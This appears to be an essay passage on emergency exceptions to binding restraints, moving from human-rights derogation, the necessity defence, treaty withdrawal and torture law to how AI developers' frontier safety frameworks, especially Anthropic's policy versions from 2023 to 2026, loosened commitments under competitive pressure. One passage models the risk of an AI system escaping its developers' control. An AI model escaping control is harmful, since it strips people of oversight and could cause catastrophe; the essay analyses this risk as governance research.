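General Groves could treat a German atomic bomb as a current danger until American troops had searched for it, because no rule assigned anyone else to decide when the danger was over. Lawmakers have tried to fill this kind of gap by specifying in advance when a restraint stops applying, by letting a party withdraw after giving notice, or by forbidding the act in every case and judging anyone who commits it afterwards.

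### Rights that no emergency suspends

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined, lets a government *derogate* from some of its obligations, which means suspend them for a time, in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The government must officially proclaim the emergency. Each measure must go no further than the situation strictly requires and may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. The government must also tell the other parties at once which provisions it has suspended and why, and tell them again when the suspension ends.

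Article 4 then lists rights that a government may never suspend, including the right to life, freedom of thought, and freedom from torture, slavery and retroactive punishment. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) explains that some rights are on the list because suspending them could never be necessary. No emergency requires a government to jail people for failing to honour a contract, for example.

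Unlike Moore, the Covenant sets no number of lives that would justify torture. It forbids certain acts absolutely and leaves governments to argue about the rest, so an official under pressure has no threshold to estimate. The drawback is that the law forbids torture even in the rare case where a threshold deontologist would allow it. These absolute bans also work like the firm barrier that Volokh recommends against slippery slopes, since people can accept a curfew more easily if it cannot lead to torture.

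The Committee, which monitors the Covenant, reads the clause narrowly. It thinks the limits on movement and assembly that the Covenant allows in normal times are generally enough for a government to manage a natural disaster or an industrial accident. Even a valid derogation does not suspend a right entirely, because the government has to justify each measure separately.

Article 4's enforcement is much weaker than its wording. The Committee complained that some governments had failed to notify anyone of their emergencies, and that it sometimes learned of one only by chance while examining a state's routine report. It can criticise a government but cannot annul its decrees. Article 4 also sets no maximum length for an emergency. Israel has kept renewing the state of emergency it declared in 1948. The Committee cites its 1998 findings on Israel in support of three concerns, including that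 some governments endanger rights they may never suspend.

### The defence of necessity

A state with no emergency clause to rely on may still have a defence of necessity. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility, reprinted in Sloane's *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* (2012). Breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot use the defence if the obligation itself excludes it, or if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity".

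Article 25 adds a condition that Walzer's tests lack, which protects everyone else's essential interests. An actor that went first with a technology capable of killing people everywhere would find that condition very hard to meet.

The leading case concerns a joint system of dams and power stations on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros, which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build in 1977. Hungary suspended its work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it in October. It later pleaded a "state of ecological necessity", arguing that the Nagymaros dam would, among other harms, have damaged the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

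The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity in 1997, applying an earlier draft of Article 25. It accepted that a country's environment is an essential interest. But the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported in 1989 that nobody knew enough to predict the dams' effects, and the judges held that fear of a possible danger was not enough. They added that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is already certain to arrive. Hungary also had other options, such as adding gravel to the riverbed or purifying river water for Budapest. These would have cost more, but the judges did not treat cost as decisive.

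Both sides had submitted extensive scientific evidence, but the Court ruled on the plea without deciding whose science was better. Someone judging a claim about a rival's technology can often do the same, leaving the hardest forecasts open and asking what the claimant had established when it acted and what else it could have done.

Necessity in this sense excuses a breach of an obligation without creating an exception to it. Even if Hungary's plea had succeeded, the treaty would have stayed in force, and Hungary conceded that it would have owed compensation.

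Czechoslovakia argued that Hungary had left it no choice but to act alone. In October 1992 it diverted more than 80 per cent of the Danube's water into a canal on its own territory. The Court held that Czechoslovakia was not entitled to do this either. Twenty years after the judgment, the two governments had still not agreed on how to carry it out.

Sloane doubts that international law should have a general defence of necessity. The Court called the defence customary law, relying only on the Commission's draft, and the Commission then cited the Court. Within a country, legislatures and courts control such a defence, but international law has few reliable equivalents. Many rules also already allow for necessity, so a state that fails a rule's own test might get a second chance under Article 25.

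The law of war mostly rules out pleas of necessity. The casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross explains that this law is intended for emergencies, so a party can plead necessity only where a rule explicitly allows it. The same reasoning applies to anyone who adopts a restraint because they expect competition to tempt them. When the competition arrives, they can hardly cite it as an unforeseen reason to abandon the restraint.

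### When the claimant helped to cause the emergency

The Court also found that even if there had been an emergency, Hungary had helped to bring it about and so could not rely on it. Hungary had asked to slow the project down in 1983, asked to speed it up in February 1989, and stopped work three months later.

Taken literally, this bar would exclude almost everyone in a technological race. An actor can go first only if it has already built most of what it needs, and building it has usually given rivals a reason to hurry. The Commission's commentary narrows the bar to actors whose contribution was substantial, not incidental. If the United States had been bound by some restraint in 1942, it could have passed this test, because it had done nothing to start the German bomb project. Its case for the hydrogen bomb would have been weaker, because Hiroshima had turned the Soviet atomic project into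 a crash programme.

Tribunals have struggled to apply the standard. Foreign investors in Argentina's gas industry sued the country over the measures it took when its economy collapsed in 2001. In 2005, the tribunal hearing a case brought by the company CMS ruled that Argentina's own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis, and rejected its plea of necessity. A year later, a different tribunal hearing LG&E's case found no proof that Argentina's policies had done so, and accepted the plea for a period of about 17 months.

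A milder rule would let claimants count only the danger they did not create. In the earlier optimistic illustration, going first removed about nine percentage points of the rival's risk and added five of the actor's own. Suppose the rival would have had a 20 per cent chance of acting if our laboratory had never joined the race, and our joining raised this to 50 per cent. We would then have caused three-fifths of the rival's risk, so only about 3.6 of the nine points would count in our favour. This is less than the five we add, so the claim fails.

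But enforcing this rule would leave the world facing a 10 per cent risk of disaster instead of 6 per cent, and people who did not start the race would suffer for the laboratory's misconduct. Someone who carelessly starts a fire should still be allowed to break down a neighbour's fence to stop it spreading. Without the rule, however, laboratories would know that they could create a danger and then invoke it, so more of them would join the race, and the risk might never fall back to 6 per cent. A reasonable compromise is to let a laboratory that helped to start the race use the exception only if it persuades somebody who did not, and to make it pay for any damage it causes by acting.

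The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) contain a stricter rule for distress, which covers someone who breaks an obligation in order to save their own life or the lives of people in their care. The usual example is a ship's captain who enters a foreign port without permission during a storm. The defence fails if the act is likely to create "a comparable or greater peril". A laboratory might well fail that test if its own act carried half the risk of its rival's, even if it did nothing to cause the emergency.

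### Leaving by notice

Some treaties have no emergency exception but let a party leave. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows this if the party decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardized its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council and say what the events are, but nobody else has to agree that they are extraordinary.

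North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993, after international inspectors asked to see two sites it wanted to keep closed. It then held talks with the United States and suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. An agreement the next year froze its plutonium production until late 2002. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice. The other parties never agreed on whether this was valid. The Security Council did not demand a retraction until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test.

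The notice period was useful in 1993 because both governments were willing to make a deal before it ran out. In 2003 it gave other states almost no time, and more time might not have helped. A government that judges its own reasons for withdrawing can withdraw whenever it is ready to accept the consequences.

The 1997 Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer of Anti-Personnel Mines is much stricter. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use these mines, and they cannot attach reservations. A member may leave by giving six months' notice and a full explanation, but if it is fighting a war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over.

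This gives a government that expects a war a reason to leave early. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice between June and August 2025, while they were at peace. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that this was the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, from the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs, cites the country's defence needs since Russia invaded Ukraine. Estonia's government, quoted by the Ukrainian news site prm.ua, objected to "unilateral restrictions on arms that the adversary does not comply with". That is a complaint about fairness, and these governments acted on it by revising the restraint openly, without breaking a promise.

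They also gave up more than an emergency would have required. If the treaty had let members suspend the ban when invaded, Finland might have stayed in and produced no mines. Instead, it plans to start producing a million in 2028. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million and that its officials have raised the idea of exporting some to allies.

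Defenders of the rule that keeps a country at war from leaving the mine ban treaty can reply that a ban on a weapon is worth little if it lapses when war begins. Mines also keep killing people after the emergency ends. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, most of them civilians. About half of these casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty, so the figure does not measure the effect of the withdrawals. Lebanon recently joined during a conflict, so danger does not always drive countries out.

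Ukraine was already at war and could not leave the Ottawa Convention. In July 2025 its parliament voted to suspend the treaty until the military threat had passed, with 299 of the 334 members present in favour. Two lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry, Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, defend the decision in a personal capacity in the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). Ukraine relied on the doctrine that a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from a treaty. The lawyers accept that another war is hardly such a change, because the drafters wrote the treaty for wars. But Ukraine also cited the collapse of the security assurances it received in 1994 and an alleged Russian intention to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation. The lawyers point out that no court is available to decide whether these grounds justify the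 suspension.

The other members rejected the suspension that December. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) adds that Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines since 2022, so its breach began well before the vote. By November 2026 it was producing and laying new ones, including drone-delivered types. Ukraine has overridden the restraint, whatever it calls the decision. Its case is far better than most because Russia had already invaded and was using mines on a huge scale. Even so, a government that claims it is no longer bound has less reason to limit and explain what it does than one that admits to breaking a rule.

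### Breaking the rule and answering for it

In his 1973 essay on dirty hands, Walzer imagined a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. The politician must immediately decide whether to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader, who probably knows where the rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the capital. He gives the order, although he believes torture is always wrong.

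Walzer wanted such a leader to feel guilty even if the order was right, and also to be punished, like the assassins in a play by Albert Camus who kill a Russian grand duke and accept that they must die for it. But he saw that usually nobody punishes a leader who breaks moral rules for reasons of state, although a state does punish people who break its laws for moral reasons.

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, proposed a way to supply the missing judge. Writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he found two familiar approaches inadequate. In the first, a government claims to apply its ordinary law unchanged in a crisis. He thought this naive or hypocritical, because officials will break the law if they think the nation's survival requires it. In the second, the government adapts the law to fit the emergency. He thought the adapted law would outlast the crisis, because courts reuse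 emergency rulings as precedents and new agencies stay in place.

Gross would keep the prohibition absolute. An official who sees no other way to avert a catastrophe breaks the law, admits it openly and waits for the public to decide. Voters and their representatives may have the official prosecuted or removed, or pass a law granting immunity. Even if they approve, the victims can receive compensation. Because officials cannot be sure of forgiveness, they should act only when the danger seems worth the risk to themselves. Others have suggested that interrogators apply to a judge for a "torture warrant". This would take the decision away from the person who wants to act, but it would also make torture lawful, which Gross wanted to avoid.

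His proposal is a good test of sincerity, because a company director who says that a rival is about to cause a disaster should be willing to risk dismissal or prison to prevent it. But sincere people also raise false alarms, and the verdict comes only after the act. The voters who judge the override are usually the people it was meant to protect, while those it harmed may be prisoners or foreigners with no vote. The biggest problem is that the proposal depends on officials admitting what they did, and the agencies most likely to torture people work in secret.

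### Interrogation in Israel

Israeli interrogators first used physical pressure in secret, then with written permission, and later subject to judgement after the fact. In 1987 the Landau Commission, led by a former president of the Supreme Court, found that interrogators of the General Security Service (GSS) had used physical pressure on prisoners for years and had lied to the courts about it since 1971. The commission rejected secrecy and turning a blind eye. It concluded that the criminal law's defence of necessity could cover "a moderate measure of physical pressure" on terrorism suspects, and listed the permitted methods in a secret annex.

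Defenders of such methods usually cite the ticking bomb, but interrogators used them far more widely. In 1998 the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem estimated that the GSS interrogated between 1,000 and 1,500 Palestinians a year and tortured about 85 per cent of them, at least 850 people. Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin said in 1995 that interrogators had violently shaken 8,000 prisoners, one of whom had died that April. Moore had expected almost no real interrogations to meet his threshold.

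B'Tselem was campaigning against these methods and had to rely on estimates, and the government denied that the methods were torture. Yet even by the government's own figures, ticking bombs do not seem to have been common enough to explain those estimates. In the same period, Israel told the UN Committee against Torture that GSS interrogations had stopped about 90 planned attacks in two years. Even if interrogators had needed to use force on five prisoners to stop each attack, that would account for only about 225 prisoners a year.

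In September 1999 nine judges of Israel's Supreme Court, led by Aharon Barak, ruled that the General Security Service (GSS) had no authority to shake prisoners, tie them in painful positions or keep them awake to break them. An interrogator who used force in a genuine emergency could still plead necessity if tried. But the judges held that because this defence is meant for an individual facing an unforeseen emergency, it could not give the agency standing permission to plan the use of force.

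This resembles Gross's proposal, except that prosecutors and courts take the public's place. The use of force apparently fell a great deal. In July 2002 the newspaper Haaretz quoted a senior GSS official as saying the agency had used exceptional methods on 90 Palestinians since the ruling, or about 32 a year. Attacks on Israelis had risen steeply from late 2000, so a lull in violence cannot explain the fall. But the official had good reason to give a low number, and human rights groups believed the true number was much higher.

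Judgement afterwards has been close to a formality. Within weeks of the ruling, the attorney general published guidelines on when he might decline to prosecute an interrogator, which reduced the uncertainty that Gross relied on. Over the next two decades, the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, which helped bring the 1999 case, counted more than 1,000 complaints against GSS interrogators and no indictments. If the ruling did reduce the use of force, the loss of written permission probably mattered more than fear of a trial.

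### Do states of emergency damage democracies?

Gross feared that emergency powers would do lasting harm to constitutional government. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, looked for such harm in data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. They found that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to lose democratic attributes, a process they call autocratization, while a state of emergency was in force.

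This is a relative increase. If a democracy had a 5 per cent chance of eroding in an ordinary year, its chance in a year of emergency would be about 8 per cent. The increase matters a great deal to a country that renews its emergency every year, but in this example a single year of emergency would still usually pass without erosion.

Lührmann and Rooney write in *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), a retitled version of their paper, that emergency powers let a leader weaken democratic institutions while keeping "the illusion of constitutional legitimacy". This mechanism is plausible, but the association between emergencies and democratic decline could arise in other ways. A war or an attempted coup may lead a government to declare an emergency and also damage its democracy directly. A leader who already plans to take more power may declare one as a convenient step. Turkey's government declared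 an emergency after a failed coup in 2016, but it had been pressuring judges and journalists for years. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge the problem when they compare a state of emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of an illness and may also worsen it.

To isolate the effect, researchers would need to compare similar crises under similar leaders, only some of whom declared an emergency, and few such pairs exist. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago's law review, considers emergency powers as one of three ways terrorism might weaken a democracy. It tentatively concludes that the other two, the growth of the state's repressive apparatus and the corrosion of democratic politics, are more likely.

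Governments can also rule by emergency methods without declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre in Jerusalem, describes a series of presidential orders in India under Narendra Modi as undeclared rule by decree. A study that counts only declared emergencies would class such periods as normal. If democracy erodes during them, declared emergencies will look less harmful by comparison than they are. The 59 per cent figure also pools emergencies that had strict time limits and outside review with those that had neither, so it doesn't help a drafter choose between those safeguards.

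## How AI companies' emergency clauses changed, 2023 to 2026

An AI company writes the emergency clause in its own frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous AI capabilities call for which safeguards. It also decides when the clause applies and can rewrite it with its own board's approval. Unlike a state leaving a treaty, it doesn't have to notify other members, who may object. The wording at any one time is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do under pressure. Changes to the wording are better evidence, because the people who made them had a clearer idea of what they would have to give up under the old wording.

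Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first company to publish such a policy. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and twice changed how the policy treats dangerous competitors.

### The extreme emergency of 2023

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required stronger security and testing than the one below. The company committed to pause training or delay a release whenever its ability to build models got ahead of its ability to meet the requirements for their level, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It expected its most important commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

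Under the policy's emergency clause, Anthropic could envisage substantially loosening the restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that an imminent global catastrophe was likely unless it was stopped, and AI had to be useful in stopping it. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would publish its case as far as possible.

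This clause comes close to Walzer's doctrine of supreme emergency. The danger had to be imminent and of an extraordinary kind, and AI had to be useful in the defence, which gave some reason to think that loosening the rules would help. Anthropic did not have to exhaust the permitted alternatives first or get governments to agree. It promised only to consult governments, one of which might have pointed out an alternative.

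A footnote dealt with less extreme competitors. Anthropic measured a model's danger against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, so a model might move down a level if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from this comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which one company's dangerous product would justify another's.

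### A lower bar in 2024

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) no longer contained the extreme-emergency clause. Under a new footnote to the paragraph on policy changes, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reason given was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If Anthropic did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

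The competitor no longer had to be a rogue state and could be an ordinary company with weaker safeguards. The word "imminently" remained, but its meaning changed from how soon a catastrophe would occur to how soon the competitor would reach a level of capability.

Anthropic's justification also changed. In 2023, it would have loosened its rules to help stop a disaster, which is the prevention reading of the reckless-rival argument. In 2024, it argued only that weaker safeguards would add little harm. This is the no-difference reading, which cannot establish an emergency.

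Anthropic listed eleven notable changes in the 2024 policy's changelog, but left out the removal of the old clause and the addition of the new footnote. A reader who relied on the changelog would have missed both.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records two smaller changes from 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. On 14 May, it decided that its third-level security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. This may well be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had to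 apply the standard to.

### The end of the unilateral promise

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company planned to do regardless of what its competitors did from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic said that "this situation has not yet arisen", but that it seemed likely enough to prepare for.

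By its own account, Anthropic faced no emergency. It revised its rule rather than using an exception or overriding a rule that still bound it, so the revision has to be defended on the grounds that the new rule is better. If a company expects to abandon a promise, it is more considerate to say so before anyone's safety depends on it. That is a reason for Anthropic to have acted early, even though the 2024 footnote already allowed it to lower its safeguards if the feared situation arrived.

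The timing suggests that the old restraint was about to become burdensome. On 10 February Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote on its policy page that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out for its models. Under the 2024 policy, if Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it had to act as though the model had. Anthropic also expected in 2024 that a model capable of dramatically speeding up AI research would need protection against theft by states. The new policy came two weeks after the February statement. It recommends roughly that level of security for the industry, while Anthropic's own plan is to carry out ambitious research projects on security. This sequence does not establish anyone's motives, and Anthropic did publish the report on sabotage risks that it had promised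 for models of this kind.

A company may weaken one restraint under competitive pressure and accept serious consequences to keep another. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* notes that on the day the new policy appeared, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use. Anthropic kept its bans on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon later designated it a supply-chain risk.

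### What now triggers a delay

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and commentators still quoted it as the current policy in November. Its commitments about competitors apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, so if AI normally became nine times as capable in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, it would have to become 81 times as capable.

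Anthropic must delay in two situations:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and wait until it can do so or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument. It must then match or exceed their overall level of safety, and wait until it does.

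If a competitor adopts a better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but it does not have to delay.

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation people describe when they make the reckless-rival argument. Anthropic may still choose to pause, as any company may, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments do not cover.

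Anthropic has also reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 it had to pause unless it could make a compelling case for an exception. Now it may continue unless it has clear evidence that its competitors are careful, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell. General Groves reversed the burden in the same way over the German bomb. One careless competitor removes Anthropic's duty to match the others. If there are five competitors and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being demonstrably careful, there is only a 33 per cent chance that all five are.

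Under the new text, Anthropic's duty to delay a dangerous model while in the lead applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The Indian Express summarised the change as meaning that Anthropic would not stop developing such a model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, but the text is looser and does not require the competitor to have released anything.

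In other respects the new policy is stricter. If AI companies together pose a high risk, and Anthropic defends continuing partly by arguing that its own contribution is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must approve the report. Under the earlier versions, Anthropic only had to consult the trust about changes to the policy. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an external review.

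| Version | What allows weaker safeguards | Evidence required | Who decides | What Anthropic discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help stop | A compelling case | The board, after consulting the trust and governments | Its case, as far as possible |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A developer that passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | No stated standard | The board, after consulting the trust | The overall risk from AI, including its own models |
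| 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | No exception needed, unless Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its close competitors are careful | Clear or strong evidence about competitors before it must delay | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, plus the board and trust if marginal risk is a major reason | How it compares with competitors, why it is continuing, and what it has done to seek regulation |

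Only the 2023 clause resembles Walzer's tests. The 2024 footnote required a serious risk, but it did not require that catastrophe be imminent or that lowering safeguards be a last resort. The 2026 policy does not need such tests because it contains no promise to stop, so the company can continue without an emergency.

The threshold for a highly capable model soon became important. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used the private report's figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times, just short of the doubling that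 the threshold required. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

Anthropic had revised the threshold a week before that date to exclude cases in which AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays level or slows because other sources of progress are drying up. On 10 November it still told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. That disclosure counts against the suspicion that Anthropic changed the threshold because its models were about to reach it.

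Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models or say when they will arrive, and that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". If one of these models is imminent, the company's obligation to delay will depend mostly on how close it believes its competitors are. Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. It will presumably find a competitor's progress even harder to judge.

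### What other companies wrote

OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements on four conditions:

1. It rigorously confirms that the situation has really changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
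4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

This clause is more demanding than Anthropic's 2024 footnote because OpenAI has to confirm something that has already happened, whereas Anthropic could have acted on a forecast that a competitor was about to pass a threshold. Few claims about reckless rivals would meet OpenAI's requirement, since most are about what a rival will do.

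The last condition gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 per cent of attempts at misuse and a careless competitor's block 50 per cent. OpenAI could reduce its own to 51 per cent and still be more protective. If the competitor then removed its safeguards altogether, OpenAI could lower its own almost to zero. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI's leadership judges whether that condition holds, with advice from an internal safety group. The clause also sets no deadline for restoring the lowered safeguards, and neither did Anthropic's clauses of 2023 and 2024.

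OpenAI's 2018 charter covers the case of a careful rival rather than a reckless one. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Someone who sincerely wants a responsible developer to win should be comfortable with this promise, because they would not mind which responsible developer won.

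In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind said that some safeguards are worth much less to society if only one company applies them, and that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted something similar. The first claim is plausible for security against theft, because a thief who cannot steal one company's model may be able to steal another's. But the condition applied to the whole framework, and Google DeepMind did not specify how many companies would have to fall short, or by how much, before it could also fall short.

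Two other companies put the comparison into their definitions of risk, so they need no separate exception. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reached the highest level of risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If another available model would serve an attacker equally well, Meta's model would not qualify. Microsoft's framework from the same month considers how much a model adds to tools already available, including models anyone can download. Under definitions like these, a competitor's release changes the assessment automatically, so the company never has to announce that it is lowering its standards because of a competitor.

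### Small steps from a moving baseline

All these clauses rely on marginal risk, which is the risk an actor adds to what already exists, rather than the total risk of its action. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems pose relatively less risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But a competitor's risk is unavoidable for Anthropic only if nothing Anthropic does affects it, which is rarely true in a race.

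The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose that in 2023 the chance of a catastrophic attack was 1 per cent a year, and that each new model, whichever company releases it, is slightly more useful to attackers than the last. The first model raises the chance to 1.5 per cent, the second to 2 per cent, and so on. Every company follows the rule that a model may add no more than half a percentage point.

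If the companies compare each model with the world of 2023, the first model passes and the second fails. If they compare it with the world on the day of release, every model passes, and after ten releases the chance of an attack is 6 per cent a year. No company has broken the rule, and each can truthfully report that its latest model made little difference, just as each of Glover's bandits could say of the beans he stole.

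Anthropic's 2023 policy guarded against this by leaving other companies' models out of the comparison. The 2024 policy also measured the danger of chemical, biological and similar weapons against the resources available online in 2023, so that the company could see how much risk current models were creating. But the footnote about competitors allowed Anthropic to disregard that measurement when deciding what safeguards to require.

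A fixed baseline also has a serious drawback. Suppose a careless competitor has already raised the risk to 6 per cent with a model that anyone can download. A careful company that withholds a weaker model, because the world of 2023 would have been safer without it, may protect nobody. The fixed baseline measures how much danger the industry has created, and the moving baseline measures how much one more release would add. A company can report both, and in 2026 Anthropic undertook to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. But its policy sets no limit on the total beyond which a small contribution is no longer an excuse. In the example, a ceiling of 3 per cent would have stopped the releases after the fourth.

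### When matching a careless competitor does no harm

A company can sometimes lower its safeguards to a competitor's level without increasing the total risk. Suppose 1,000 people want to use AI to carry out a catastrophic attack, and each would have a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding with the competitor's unprotected model. Together they pose a risk of about 1 per cent. If all of them can use that model, and the company's model is no better for carrying out an attack, removing its safeguards leaves the risk at about 1 per cent.

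This result no longer holds if the example changes slightly. If 400 of the would-be attackers cannot get the competitor's model, perhaps because it needs expensive hardware, removing our safeguards raises the risk from 0.6 to 1 per cent. If our model is more capable and doubles each attacker's chance of success, removing the safeguards doubles the risk to 2 per cent. And if the competitor repairs its safeguards a month later, attackers will use our model instead.

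The argument hardly works when the danger is that developers lose control of their own AI. Suppose each of two companies has an independent 5 per cent chance of building a system that escapes control and causes a catastrophe. The total risk is 9.75 per cent, of which the second company adds 4.75 points, only a quarter of a point less than it would add without a reckless competitor. A company that invokes marginal risk should therefore say which danger it means, because an argument that is sound for misuse by customers may be almost worthless for a system that escapes.

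Competitors may also respond to Anthropic's 2026 revision. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, welcomes the new public reports but notes that they still rely largely on the company's self-reporting. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without making up for it. If they do, the revision will have helped create the careless competitors it was meant to prepare for.

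### A corrected mistake or a broken promise?

Anthropic (2026) said it based the February revision on more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. It had hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies and that these would become industry standards or shape the law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish frameworks, and California and New York passed laws that require such frameworks. But governments moved slowly, and companies and researchers did not agree on how dangerous particular models were.

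Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments and advocated the change from within, thinks such specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals. He and other defenders of the change can also point out that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its policy. The 2023 version included a procedure for revisions, and in the 2024 footnote the company warned that it might lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

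These facts show that Anthropic did not violate its policy by changing it, but not that people had been wrong to rely on it. The 2023 document called the main commitments binding and described the kind of emergency in which Anthropic might loosen them, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that ordinary competition would not be enough to loosen them. Anthropic seems to have understood the old promise this way too. In the introduction to version 3.0, it wrote that the previous policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which overlooks its own footnote.

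In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he thinks it broke important promises that people had relied on, and made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. In his view, taking back even a soft commitment does harm, however good the reason. Similarly, an employer may be entitled to change its pension scheme, but staff who turned down other jobs because of the old scheme still have a complaint.

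Anthropic benefited from its reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He does not say how many were thinking of its promise to pause. The revision was still damaging trust in the company in November 2026, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the organisers cited the February decision among their reasons.

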